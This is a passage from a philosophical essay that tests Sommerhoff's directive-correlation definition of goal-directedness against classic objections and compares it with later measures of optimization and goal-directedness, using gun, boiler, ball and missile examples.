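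Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers every good regulator, including the complicated ones that Conant and Ashby excluded, but some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it always has the same "belief", that the door and its surroundings are in the regulating set and will still be in it a moment later. Virgo and colleagues do not recommend taking this seriously, and they contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also stress that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and which regulating set to use, so a different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system.

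Because a single regulating set is enough, this definition of regulation is much weaker than Sommerhoff's relation. If the outside temperature doesn't change during the night, a house with the boiler jammed at 1.5 degrees an hour never leaves the joint state "room at 20, outside at 5". The jammed boiler is therefore a good regulator, and the observer attributes to it a permanent belief that it is 5 degrees outside. A boiler with a working outdoor sensor has a regulating set that also includes nights at 5 below zero and every other temperature it can cope with, and the belief attributed to it changes with the sensor's reading. To tell the two boilers apart, we have to compare how many kinds of night their regulating sets can include, which is Sommerhoff's range.

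## Objections to the definition and the replies

The British embryologist C. H. Waddington reviewed the book for *Nature* in 1951, the year after it appeared, in *The Logic of Adaptation*. Philosophers took longer to criticize it. Bedau lists Morton Beckner, who wrote on biological thought in 1959, among those who attempted an account like Sommerhoff's. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) quotes Russell Ackoff and Fred Emery, who blamed the lack of debate on "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions". Also in 1976, Andrew Woodfield devoted a chapter of his book *Teleology* to Sommerhoff. According to a review by Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira, he analysed directive correlation in detail and then attacked it with counterexamples. Critics aimed most of the other well-known objections at Nagel or Braithwaite, and these may not work against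 Sommerhoff's two clauses.

### A gun that always misses by the same angle

Whoever applies the definition chooses the goal, and the clauses put very few limits on the choice. Suppose a knock has bent the sights of the town's gun so that it always points one bearing too high, using bearing 2 against course 1, bearing 3 against course 2, and so on up to course 7. Let G be the event that the shell passes exactly one course beyond the aircraft. Clause (a) holds because a different course would change both the aircraft's position and the gun's bearing. Clause (b) holds because G occurs every time, and exchanging any two of the bearings would prevent it in both cases. No law of nature forces the gun to point where it does. The gun is therefore directively correlated with the aircraft, with missing by one course as its goal.

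The words "but no others" exclude the goal of simply missing, since most exchanges of bearings would replace one miss with another, but they still allow a precisely described pattern of misses, however complicated. Any table that gives every course a different bearing satisfies both clauses if the goal is the pattern of hits and misses that the table produces.

Douglas Ehring raised a similar difficulty for Nagel in 1984. He imagined a bird of prey that systematically misses its target and usually wounds its prey instead of killing it. As Tugby explains, everything this bird does or would do suggests that its goal is to wound, although the example assumes it is trying to kill. Bedau argues more generally that a malfunctioning system can return to the wrong state as reliably as a sound one returns to the right state, so a definition based on what the system reliably reaches counts the wrong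 state as its goal.

Naming G in advance removes part of the problem. A crew who fill in their table of bearings by rolling a die have almost no chance of getting all eight right. An investigator who picks the goal after seeing the table needs only the eight bearings to be different, which happens in about one table in 416. If she may also drop inconvenient courses from the range, she will nearly always find a goal that fits, since such a table contains about five different bearings on average. Having to name the goal and the range before the first shot prevents such choices after the fact, but someone who knows about the bent sights could still name "one course beyond" in advance and be right every time.

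Another proposal is to allow only goals that help the system survive. Ehring's bird eats what it kills, so killing would qualify and wounding would not. But a torpedo destroys itself when it reaches its goal. Woodfield imagined a calf with a genetic abnormality that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of a teat. The calf gets no milk, yet it is plainly trying to suck the tail. Woodfield used the example to reject a theory he had constructed himself, in which goals had to benefit the animal.

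A better reply is that Sommerhoff's definition lets us choose the interval. Suppose the crew see their shells going wide and, after a few days, aim one bearing lower. Let C be the knock, E the error it caused in the sights, and R the crew's correction. A different knock would have led to a different correction but the same hits, so hitting is the goal over that longer interval. Likewise, if Ehring's bird would change its strike after enough prey had escaped, and keep changing it until it killed, then killing is its goal on that timescale.

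This reply fails where no correction would ever follow, as with a misaligned torpedo that nobody inspects. The definition then implies that the torpedo is directed at the water behind the ship. Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to accept that kind of conclusion. Tugby reports that in 1950 they pointed out that a weapon could be organized to kill innocent people even though its designer intended something else. We can accept the conclusion about the torpedo too if we read the definition as a test of whether a system is directed at a stated goal. The definition cannot pick out *the* goal of a system from all the goals that satisfy its clauses.

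In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour or by looking for them in its internal states. This conclusion is too strong for directive correlation, because once investigators have agreed on C, R, E, G and the range, whether the definition's clauses are satisfied is not a matter of opinion. The conclusion is more plausible as a claim about how investigators come to agree on G.

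### By-products

If every hit on an aircraft scatters wreckage over the fields and no miss does, the eight combinations of bearing and course that lead to a hit are also the eight that lead to wreckage. The clauses depend on G only through the combinations that lead to it. So if the gun is directively correlated with the aircraft for the goal of hitting it, it is also directively correlated for the goal of scattering wreckage over the fields. Woodfield used a similar argument against Braithwaite. As Quilici Gonzales and colleagues describe it, behaviour that ends in a single final stage may serve any of several goals, which makes it hard to identify the one the animal was pursuing.

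The bang of the gun is less of a problem for the definition, because clause (b) excludes making a noise as the goal. Every shot makes a bang, whatever the bearing, so exchanging two bearings would not prevent it.

To determine whether the goal is the hit or the wreckage, an investigator has to find circumstances in which one occurs without the other. When a frog catches a passing fly, it swallows something that is both food and a small dark object. In a pond where all small dark moving objects are edible, the definition's clauses hold for both goals. But frogs also snap at small pellets moved past them. Over a range of circumstances that includes pellets as well as flies, the clauses hold only for the goal of swallowing a small dark object.

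Most biologists would rather say that the frog's goal is food. They can defend this by placing C many generations back. If the edible things around ponds had been large and pale, frogs would probably have evolved to snap at large pale things, so over that interval food is the goal. The frog then has one goal on the timescale of a snap and another on the timescale of evolution, which is a problem only for someone who expects it to have a single goal.

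Requiring a benefit would not exclude by-products either. Woodfield held that an organ's functions are the things it does that are good for the organism, and he accepted that the sound of the heartbeat would be a function of the heart if it had some beneficial effect. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues reply that the sound does have a benefit, since doctors use it in diagnosis, but nobody thinks the heart is for making a sound. Sommerhoff's clauses handle this case better because the heartbeat is matched to the body's need for blood and not to the doctor's need to hear it. A heart beats faster when the legs need more blood, but it does not beat harder when a thick coat muffles its sound.

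### Acts that fail

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat catches no mouse, so a definition that requires success cannot explain why we say it is hunting one. Lowell Nissen later complained that Braithwaite and others had produced theories of "trial and success", which left out the many behaviours that never reach their goal. The definition could be changed to cover what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, but Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. By this test, its crouching is also directed at cream.

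Sommerhoff's definition deals with the cream better, because clause (a) concerns the crouching itself and not what the cat would do next. Suppose the cat has heard scratching in the wall. C is the place the scratching came from, E is the hole from which the mouse will emerge, and R is the hole the cat chooses. If the mouse had been scratching behind the stove, the cat would have crouched there. If a bowl of cream in the next room had been upstairs instead, the cat would have crouched in the same place, so the crouching is matched to the mouse and not to the cream.

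Clause (b) causes more difficulty. If the mouse has died inside the wall, the cat's crouching this morning does not satisfy it. The best reply is the same as for the hawk that missed its pigeon. Over the mornings when a live mouse is scratching, the cat's choice of hole satisfies both clauses, and the cat chose its hole in the same way this morning. Woodfield borrowed another example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which a fish struggles in vain to escape from a net. Struggling does free a fish from waterweed or a torn net, but an intact net is outside the range of circumstances over which the correlation holds.

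This leaves open how far outside the range an act may lie and still count as an attempt. Woodfield considered adding, on Braithwaite's behalf, that the behaviour would have reached its goal if there had been no obstacles. Tugby objects that nobody can list every possible obstacle, and that if "obstacle" just means whatever prevents the goal, the addition is trivial. It would not then exclude the rusted gun, which would also hit every aircraft if nothing, including the rust, prevented it.

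Tugby finds the same trouble in attempts to define dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble. One might define a live wire as one from which current would flow into any conductor that touched it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts off the power at the instant of contact, so that no current would flow even though the wire is live until then. Similarly, the cat's owner may be standing by with some salmon, ready to offer it the moment a mouse appears. The cat would then abandon the mouse it had been hunting. In Nissen's earlier example, a person has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock.

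David Lewis proposed repairing the analysis of dispositions by assuming that the object keeps the relevant inner properties for long enough. For the cat, this means assuming it stays in the state that made it crouch. The repair does not help when the interference comes from outside. For example, a pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction without changing the uranium.

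Sommerhoff has less need of a general formula that excludes obstacles, because each claim of directive correlation applies only to a stated range of conditions. A zoologist can say that the cat's choice of hole is matched to the mouse when the mouse is alive and the owner is out. She can test this by arranging those conditions, and the claim might turn out to be false, so it is not trivial. But it answers a narrower question than "What is the cat after?", which is not limited to particular conditions.

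Probability offers another way to allow for failure. Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more likely something is to move towards its goal than away from it after a disturbance, compared with chance. They calculate this from many paths, so a bacterium that never reaches the sugar can still have a high score. We can make a similar comparison for the guns by matching a crew's bearings to the eight courses at random and working out the average number of hits. The crew with two exchanged entries hit six aircraft, compared with an average of one at random, so it makes sense to call their two misses failed attempts. The rusted gun hits one aircraft either way. Someone still has to decide how far above chance behaviour must be to count as goal-directed, and Lee and McShea deliberately set no cut-off.

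### Goals that leave room to spare

In another of Conant and Ashby's examples, the system to be regulated is an airport. R is what happens in the control tower, and S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. Suppose two aircraft each have fuel for an hour and are due to land ten minutes apart. Exchanging their landing times would do no harm, but if the first had fuel for only five minutes, the same exchange would make it crash. Under clause (b), the one harmless exchange is enough to disqualify the controllers, even though they are obviously directing the aircraft to safe landings.

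Ashby's set-theoretic version, which drops the words "but no others", covers the airport example, but it also covers some by-products that the original wording excludes, such as the bang of the gun.

A compromise, which comes from neither Sommerhoff nor Ashby, is to require that the pairing matter at least somewhere. In the earlier notation, both clauses would give way to this condition:

r(cᵢ) together with e(cᵢ) leads to G for every i, and r(cᵢ) together with e(cⱼ) does not lead to G for at least one choice of i and j.

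Clause (a) is no longer needed. If r(cᵢ) and r(cⱼ) were the same response, then r(cᵢ) and e(cⱼ) would be the pair that occurs when C is cⱼ, and that pair leads to G. So the two responses must differ, and by the same argument the two environmental conditions must differ.

Dropping clause (a) is an advantage, because the clause is also too strict when a response can succeed without being exact. If a shell's burst reaches the courses on either side, a crew can hit all eight courses with only three bearings, 2, 5 and 7. The crew is certainly aiming, but it uses the same bearing for courses 1 and 2, which violates clause (a). An ordinary thermostat that can only switch a boiler on or off violates the clause for the same reason.

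The revised condition still excludes the shell that covers the whole sky. The table assumes a crew that uses, for each course, the bearing with the same number. The crew could swap two of its eight bearings in 28 ways.

| Shell | Exchanges that make both shots miss, out of 28 | Average hits in 8 with bearings dealt out at random | Meets the revised condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits only the matching course | 28 | 1 | Yes |
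| Also reaches neighbouring courses | 21 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Covers the whole sky | 0 | 8 | No |

Requiring only one failed exchange is a low standard. A shell that missed only when the gun pointed at the opposite edge of the sky would meet it, with 1 failed exchange out of 28. Giving the number of failed exchanges is more informative than a yes or no.

### Beliefs, benefits and ancestors

No change to the definition's clauses would satisfy Woodfield. He thought that behaviour converging on an end state may be evidence of a goal, but that having a goal does not consist in such behaviour. He also held that negative feedback explains how a system reaches a goal, not what it is for the system to have one. His own account begins with desire and belief. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues use the example of Peter, who took an antibiotic in order to cure his flu. On Woodfield's analysis, Peter wanted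 to cure his flu and believed that an antibiotic would help. This desire and belief produced and sustained a second desire, to take the antibiotic. Once Peter also believed that the moment was right, that second desire led to an inner state that controlled the act of taking it.

Woodfield's example is stronger than he needs, because antibiotics have no effect on the flu virus. No dose would have cured Peter, yet he took the antibiotic in order to get well. Scheffler had made the same point with people who search for the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone, and Ehring raised the problem of impossible goals for Nagel. Appealing to a range or a probability doesn't solve the problem, because an alchemist has no matched pairs and his most careful work is no more likely to produce the stone than random stirring.

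In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) hold that an agent pursues a goal if it acts to achieve that goal, even if it fails or cannot succeed. For example, a political organization may pursue a just society that nobody can fully achieve.

Sommerhoff could reply that the alchemist's tending of his fire is directively correlated with the state of the fire, and that the further goal exists only in what the alchemist wants and believes. This concedes that some human purposes involve more than directive correlation. The concession matters little in biology, where desires and beliefs could not explain processes such as the regrowth of a newt's lens from its iris.

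Woodfield extended his account to creatures and machines without minds by allowing inner states analogous to desires and beliefs. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept his analysis but think it does not go far enough, because desire and belief may be as puzzling as goal-directed behaviour. The analogues are even more puzzling. The most natural way to explain why a chemical state in a root is analogous to a desire for water is that it makes the root grow in a way that fits where the water is, and would have made it grow differently if the water had been elsewhere. But this explanation relies on directive correlation, which the analogues were meant to replace.

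Ward (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which an inner state that directs behaviour counts as a representation only if it can contribute to an outcome through different sorts of behaviour. A hawk's hunger might pass, since it can lead the hawk to soar, wait on a branch or dive. The state of a boiler's outdoor sensor would fail, because it can only turn the flame up or down. If having a goal required a representation in this sense, simple regulators and many reflexes would have no goals. This is a reason to treat representations as one means of achieving directive correlation rather than as part of its definition.

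Levin and Resnik defend words such as "intelligence" and "goal" by their usefulness in experiments. They cite work in which a stimulus during the first 24 hours was enough to make a vertebrate regrow a leg over a year and a half, without anyone controlling the individual cells. But a brief trigger can also start a fixed sequence, as a push starts a row of dominoes. To show that the growth is directed towards a leg, an experimenter would have to do what Sommerhoff's clauses describe, which is to interfere with the growth partway and see whether the cells then do something different that still produces a leg.

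Bedau's requirement of a benefit is easier to combine with the clauses. He explains that a process is good for something only if that thing has interests of its own, independent of how others value it, and the process promotes them. Water is good for a plant but not for the vortex in an emptying bath, although the vortex also lasts only as long as water keeps arriving. This requirement would exclude the gun's goal of missing by one course, provided that nobody gains from the misses, and also Woodfield's calf, which gains nothing from the tail.

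The requirement also leaves open why a plant has interests and a vortex has none, a question Bedau leaves to a theory of value. Answering that a plant's activities are directed towards keeping it alive would be circular, because the requirement already uses interests to explain goals. Bedau considers this kind of circle and thinks the two theories might still be informative together. Sommerhoff could not have accepted such a circle, since he wanted to define directedness in the vocabulary of physics.

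Many philosophers of biology define purpose by history instead. Hearts exist because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, and on this view that makes pumping blood their purpose. This explains Ehring's bird well. If its ancestors survived because their strikes killed, then killing is the standard for judging its strikes, even if they all fail. Sommerhoff's clauses provide no such standard unless C is far enough in the past.

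Given his aim, Sommerhoff's answer is that he defined goal-directedness, not its cause. Tugby attributes this position to the whole tradition, whose members treat goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property of how a system is organized, which even a system that arose by accident could have. For example, natural selection has not yet acted on a useful new reflex in the first animal born with it. On the historical view, the reflex therefore has no goal in that animal, but the same reflex does have one in a distant descendant. A physiologist could test both animals without finding any difference in what they do.

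In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama base the norms that make error possible on how an organism maintains itself rather than on its history, so an animal with no evolutionary past could still make mistakes. They treat goals as temporary attractors, states towards which the interplay of sensing and moving tends, and link these goals as means and ends to the maintenance of the whole organism.

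The definition's clauses refer only to a system's responses and circumstances, for every value that C could take, over every interval. If two systems would match in all of these, no rewording of the clauses can make one goal-directed and the other not. The objections about harmless exchanges and occasional misses do not require the two systems to differ, so a repair may be enough to meet them. Woodfield, however, would distinguish the systems if only one had anything like desires, Bedau if only one had interests, and the historian if only one had the right ancestors. Tugby would reject the definition for another reason, since he takes seriously the idea that goal-directedness is an irreducible power, which explains what a system would do and does not consist in it. A repair may also meet the objection about by-products, provided some experiment could separate the by-product from the goal.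 If none could, anyone who still insists that the crew are aiming at the aircraft and not at the wreckage must be relying on something other than what the crew would do.

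## Basins of attraction, robustness and measures of optimization

Several objections to Sommerhoff's definition arise because it requires dividing a scene into a response and an environment. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization without that division. An *optimizing system*, in this definition, tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and still does so when something disturbs it on the way. The essay is part of AI safety research, but many of its examples are more everyday, such as a tree, a ball in a valley and a team of builders.

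### Targets without a division

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x of 1, computes the slope of (x² − 2)² at that point, moves downhill by a thousandth of the slope, and repeats. The first step takes it from 1 to 1.004. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

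The program reaches the square root of two from only some first estimates, although Flint wrote that any number would work. Its basin of attraction has edges, as Flint says every basin does. From −1 the program goes to minus the square root of two. From 0 it stops at once because the slope there is zero. From 30 its estimates swing back and forth ever more widely until the computer can no longer store them.

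Builders recover from disturbance in a similar way. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. Balls bouncing around a billiard table do not recover, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. A nudged satellite settles into a different orbit. A capped bottle keeps its water in, but it is not an optimizing system either, because a water molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

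In each case Flint looks at the whole system, builders and bricks together, and asks which states it tends toward. We can sometimes separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on, as with a robot that moves a vase, but not in a growing tree. Flint compares asking whether a person's liver is an optimizer to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

This avoids the difficulty with the weight on a spring, where the answer depended on which part E belonged to. But Flint has to count a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. Nagel and Sommerhoff had both tried to exclude such cases.

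Flint's definition closely resembles Sommerhoff's, but there is no sign that Sommerhoff's idea influenced him, and the likeness is best regarded as a parallel. Flint compares his idea with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Eric Drexler, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, and with the theory of dynamical systems, but mentions neither Sommerhoff nor Ashby. The closest link in later work is a joking complaint about Conant and Ashby's jargon by Harwood, who explained the good regulator theorem while on a fellowship in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are). His example was "coenetic variables", so Sommerhoff's term had reached the field by 2024.

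### From a range to a basin

Directive correlation and basins of attraction are related in one direction only. Suppose a response is directively correlated with its environment, for a goal G, over a range K of values of C. For each c in K, let x(c) be the complete state the system and its surroundings would have at t0 if C had the value c and everything else were as it actually is. A deterministic law maps each state at t0 to exactly one state at t2. Let B be the set of states at t0 that the law maps into G.

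Now take any c in K. Starting from x(c), the law produces the response r(c) and the environmental condition e(c) at t1. By clause (b), that pair leads to G at t2, so x(c) belongs to B. Since c could have been any value in K,

{x(c) : c in K} ⊂ B.

If whatever reaches G stays there, B is part of the basin of attraction of G. An aircraft that has been hit stays hit, so the gun meets this condition. The weight on a frictionless spring does not, because it passes through its midpoint without stopping.

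The proof uses only half of clause (b). It does not use clause (a) or the words "but no others", which are the conditions that a basin can fail to meet.

The gun's basin is larger than its range. Before the crew act, the gun may be pointing along any of eight bearings and the aircraft may be on any of eight courses, which makes 64 combinations. A crew that aims according to the observed course turns the gun from any initial bearing to the one that matches that course. All 64 combinations are therefore in the basin, and they end up as the 8 matched pairs of bearing and course.

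### A basin without a directive correlation

The jammed boiler has a basin of attraction too. On a night of 5 degrees, its room follows the law

T (one hour later) = T + (5 − T)/10 + 1.5 = T + (20 − T)/10.

The gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees shrinks by a tenth every hour. If an open door has let the room cool to 15 degrees, it warms to 15.5 after an hour and to 18.3 after ten. The house with the working outdoor sensor follows the same law that night. If we disturb only the indoor temperature, both houses pass Flint's test, although one boiler responds to nothing. To tell them apart, we have to include the weather among the disturbances.

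The ball is a harder case because no change of weather exposes it. Put a ball in a shallow bowl of oil thick enough to bring it back as quickly as possible without overshooting. In suitable units, a ball at position x with velocity v will be at

(x + (x + v)s)e⁻ˢ

after a further s seconds. Let G be that the ball is within a tenth of a millimetre of the bottom after 11 seconds and stays there. We release the ball from rest at 4 centimetres and then at 2, and after one second exchange the velocities, as we did with the spring.

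| Case | Position at 1 second (cm) | Velocity at 1 second (cm per second) | Distance from the bottom at 11 seconds (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released at 4 cm | 2.94 | −1.47 | 0.008 |
| Released at 2 cm | 1.47 | −0.74 | 0.004 |
| Position from 4 cm, velocity from 2 cm | 2.94 | −0.74 | 0.011 |
| Position from 2 cm, velocity from 4 cm | 1.47 | −1.47 | 0.001 |

All four cases succeed. The ball passes Flint's test because it reaches the bottom from anywhere in the bowl, even if it is tapped on the way. It fails the exchange test because every combination of position and velocity within these limits leads to the bottom. A frictionless spring passed the exchange test only because its goal was to be at the midpoint at one exact moment.

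We can see the difference by listing the pairs of R and E that lead to G at t1. For the ball, every combination of these positions and velocities does. For the gun, 8 of the 64 pairs do, one for each course. Flint's definition compares the size of a basin with the size of its target, whereas Sommerhoff's depends on which combinations succeed, so we can't tell from the size of a basin whether anything in it is directively correlated.

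Flint also imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it. He treats adding the robot as a gradual increase in robustness. By Sommerhoff's clauses, the robot adds something new, because it would have acted differently if the barrier had been in a different place, and the movements that clear one barrier would leave the ball stuck behind another.

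Flint also distinguishes the two systems by what he calls *retargetability*. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill, but no tiny change makes a ball in a valley roll somewhere else. The town's gun is also retargetable, because someone can rewrite the crew's table of bearings without touching the gun. Retargetability and the exchange test both require that the response could have been paired differently with the circumstances.

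### Ashby's step from equilibrium

Ashby wrote a journal entry in 1961 about getting from equilibrium to directive correlation. He noted on the same pages that when a set shrinks, any set related to it also shrinks. The index on ashby.info gives only summaries, but the gun example illustrates how such an argument could go.

If the aircraft holds course 3, the crew turn the gun to bearing 3 and leave it there, so bearing 3 is an equilibrium. If the aircraft holds course 4 instead, the equilibrium moves to bearing 4. Before the crew act, all 64 pairs of course and bearing are possible, and knowing the course doesn't help us predict the bearing. Once the gun reaches equilibrium, only 8 pairs remain, and the course determines the bearing. If those are the pairs that hit the aircraft, the course and bearing are directively correlated. This requires the course to vary, because a single course has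 only one equilibrium and gives the bearing no variation to match.

If you slide a small bowl with a ball in it to either of two places on a table, the ball comes to rest at the bottom of the bowl, so its position depends on where you put the bowl. If the ball were instead where it would have been after the other move, it would be lying on the table outside the bowl. With "the ball is in the bowl" as the goal, the ball is therefore directively correlated with the bowl. The definition includes this case, as it does the two logs in the harbour, though hardly anyone wants it to include either.

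Ashby went further in *Design for a Brain*, claiming that isolated systems whose states determine what happens next always go towards equilibrium, and that any stable subsystem turns out to have parts "co-ordinated in their defence against disturbance" (quoted in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a page of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi). Shalizi thinks Ashby had a point but overstated the first claim, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never settle. He would replace "equilibrium" with "attractor". The second claim is also too strong if coordination means directive correlation, because the ball in oil is stable even though its position and velocity need no coordination to bring it back.

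### A gust after the shot

A gun can have a wide basin of attraction and still be easy to defeat. If someone knocks the gun onto another bearing before it fires, the crew will turn it back. But once the shell is in the air, nobody can correct for a gust that pushes the aircraft 40 metres sideways.

Suppose a homing missile halves its sideways error every second and destroys an aircraft if it arrives within 5 metres of it. If a gust produces an error of 40 metres with three seconds to go, the error falls to 20, 10 and then 5 metres, and the missile hits. If the same gust comes with two seconds to go, the missile arrives 10 metres away and misses. Gusts that each add 2.5 metres of error can recur every second indefinitely without causing a miss, because the total error is at most 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 and so on, which stays below 5 metres.

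We can treat each second of the missile's flight as a separate directive correlation. C is the error at the start of the second, E is the distance the missile has to make up, R is its sideways movement, and G is the halving of the error. An error of 40 metres to the left requires a movement of 20 metres to the right, while an error of 20 metres to the right requires a movement of 10 metres to the left. If we exchange the two movements, the errors grow to 50 and 40 metres. Both clauses therefore hold for each second.

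A gust that arrives during one second comes too late to be part of that second's C, but it is part of the next second's. So a system that reaches its goal by matching its responses to circumstances needs a chain of directive correlations to survive disturbances on the way. Each step must also leave the missile, after any gust, with an error that the next step can handle. If the missile cannot detect aircraft more than 200 metres off its line, a gust that puts the aircraft 300 metres off that line breaks the chain, however well each step works within its range.

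Friction makes the ball in oil robust in the same way without any chain, so robustness does not show that a system is correcting anything.

A reviewer of Flint's essay called the words "despite perturbations" redundant, because a disturbance that leaves a system in its basin cannot stop it from reaching the target. This is true, but the gun example shows why Flint was right to mention disturbances separately. Before the shot, all 64 combinations of course and bearing are in the basin, but after it only 8 combinations of the aircraft's and shell's courses are. A basin that is wide at the start can therefore be very narrow later, which a list of the successful starting states does not reveal.

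Flint's definition has the same difficulty with failure as clause (b). The 2021 survey *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* separates two kinds of competence, how far a system can get towards its goal and how efficiently it gets there, and suggests that having a goal requires only a little of the first. A poor chess player wants to win as much as a good one does. But a player who nearly always loses does not tend towards a won game from a broad set of positions, so by Flint's definition the player and board together are not an optimizing system with winning as the target.

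### Where the starting point goes

If many starting states lead to the same end, we can't infer from the end where the system began. Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that, in physical terms, goal-directed behaviour consists in this loss of information, which the essay measures as a fall in entropy. For example, we could conclude that a car drives itself if it reached a stadium from anywhere in the city, in any traffic, but not from a single trip.

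The fundamental laws of physics are reversible, however, so we could work out the initial state from a complete description of the final one. The information must therefore have gone somewhere we are not looking. Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that opens a door between two chambers of gas for molecules coming from the right and shuts it on those coming from the left, until all the gas is on the left. If we look only at the gas, its entropy has fallen, and the gas seems to "want" to shrink. But the demon needed a record of where each molecule came from, and when we include its memory, the entropy has not changed.

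How much the ball warms the oil depends on where it started. A ball released at 4 centimetres warms the oil four times as much as one released at 2, so we could tell the two releases apart with a sufficiently sensitive thermometer, even after both balls had stopped. On the frictionless spring, the weight's speed at the midpoint depends on where it started. The weight released at 10 centimetres crosses the midpoint at 7.9 centimetres per second, and the one released at 20 crosses at 15.7. They seem to have reached the same state only if we ignore their speeds.

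Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing where to draw their borders, and that any fall in entropy, however trivial, allows observers to ascribe a goal. On this view, even the ball has a goal. Whether a goal is worth ascribing depends on how well it predicts what will happen, relative to the effort involved. For example, if Maxwell's demon worked only some of the time, ascribing to the gas the goal of shrinking would give wrong predictions whenever the demon stopped.

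Samengo's account compares the beginning of a process with its end, whereas Sommerhoff's clauses also concern the middle. If pilots choose equally among eight courses, the choice contains 3 bits of information. By clause (a), each course leads to a different bearing, so the gun's bearing at t1 also contains all 3 bits. At t2 the gun hits the target whichever course the pilot chose, so a record of hits and misses contains none of that information. A directively correlated system has to retain information about C until it has responded, and only then can the outcome lose it. The ball can lose information about its starting point immediately, because its later motion doesn't have to be matched to that point. This difference between the gun and the ball holds wherever we draw the boundary of either system.

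### Scoring the gun

Numerical measures of optimization let us compare these ideas on a single case. Suppose that the eight courses are points of the compass, so that course 1 comes after course 8 and every course has a neighbour on both sides. The simplest measure is Sommerhoff's range. The gun whose crew follow the observed course satisfies both clauses on all eight courses.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. We find the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened. If that share is q, the optimization power in bits is

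log₂(1/q).

When the gun fires one shot at an aircraft on a known course, one bearing in eight hits, so a hit scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A miss scores 0 because every possible outcome is at least as good as a miss.

This scores an outcome, so the rusted gun also gets 3 bits when an aircraft happens to take course 3. Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that something is optimizing, but evidence from a single shot can mislead. He also says that describing a system as an optimizer should help us predict its behaviour more simply than a mechanical description would. It does when we can still predict where the system will end up after disturbing it so much that we lose track of its intermediate steps. We don't need to say that a coin that always lands heads *wants* to land heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much.

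The score also depends on what would have happened without any optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review from 2023, defines its measures using a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action. Suppose the default is to leave the gun rusted at bearing 3, and half of all pilots take course 3. Half the shots would then hit anyway, so a hit scores 1 bit instead of 3. We therefore also have to choose a default distribution before we can score the gun.

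*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a pattern of behaviour instead of an outcome. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better we predict the system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by assuming that all actions are equally likely.

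Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that goes towards it 80 per cent of the time scores about 0.28 bits.

To apply the measure to the gun, we need a prediction for crews of every level of skill. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves a given average success. Such a crew chooses the right bearing with some probability p and divides the remaining probability equally among the other seven. If the real crew hit with frequency h, the best prediction sets p equal to h, and the score is

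3 + h log₂ h + (1 − h) log₂((1 − h)/7),

where a term that begins with zero counts as zero. When h is 1, the score is 3 bits. When h is 1/8, as it is for a crew who roll a die, it is 0.

| Gun and goal | Courses over which both clauses hold | Optimization power, average per shot (bits) | Maximum entropy goal-directedness (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew follow the observed course; goal is a hit | 8 | 3 | 3 |
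| Two entries exchanged; goal is a hit | 6 | 2.25 | 1.49 |
| Rusted onto bearing 3; goal is a hit | None | 0.38 | 0 |
| Always one bearing too high; goal is a hit | None | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always one bearing too high; goal is to pass one course beyond | 8 | 3 | 3 |

On all three measures, the first gun gets the maximum score, and a gun whose shell covers the whole sky gets no credit for its hits.

The gun that always misses by the same angle scores 0.19 bits on the goal of hitting because it never hits, whereas a gun pointed at random would hit once in eight shots on average. We can therefore predict the first gun's bearings a little better by assuming that it avoids the right one. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a system that does as badly as possible by some standard may score as highly as one that does as well as possible. They mention that one could give the score a minus sign when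 the system does worse than chance, which would make the gun's score −0.19.

The same gun gets the maximum score on every measure if its goal is taken to be "pass one course beyond the aircraft". Both later measures therefore keep Sommerhoff's free choice of goal. MacDermott and colleagues extend theirs to cases where nobody knows the goal, by searching a class of possible goals for those that best predict the behaviour. This search would find the gun's constant miss if the class included it.

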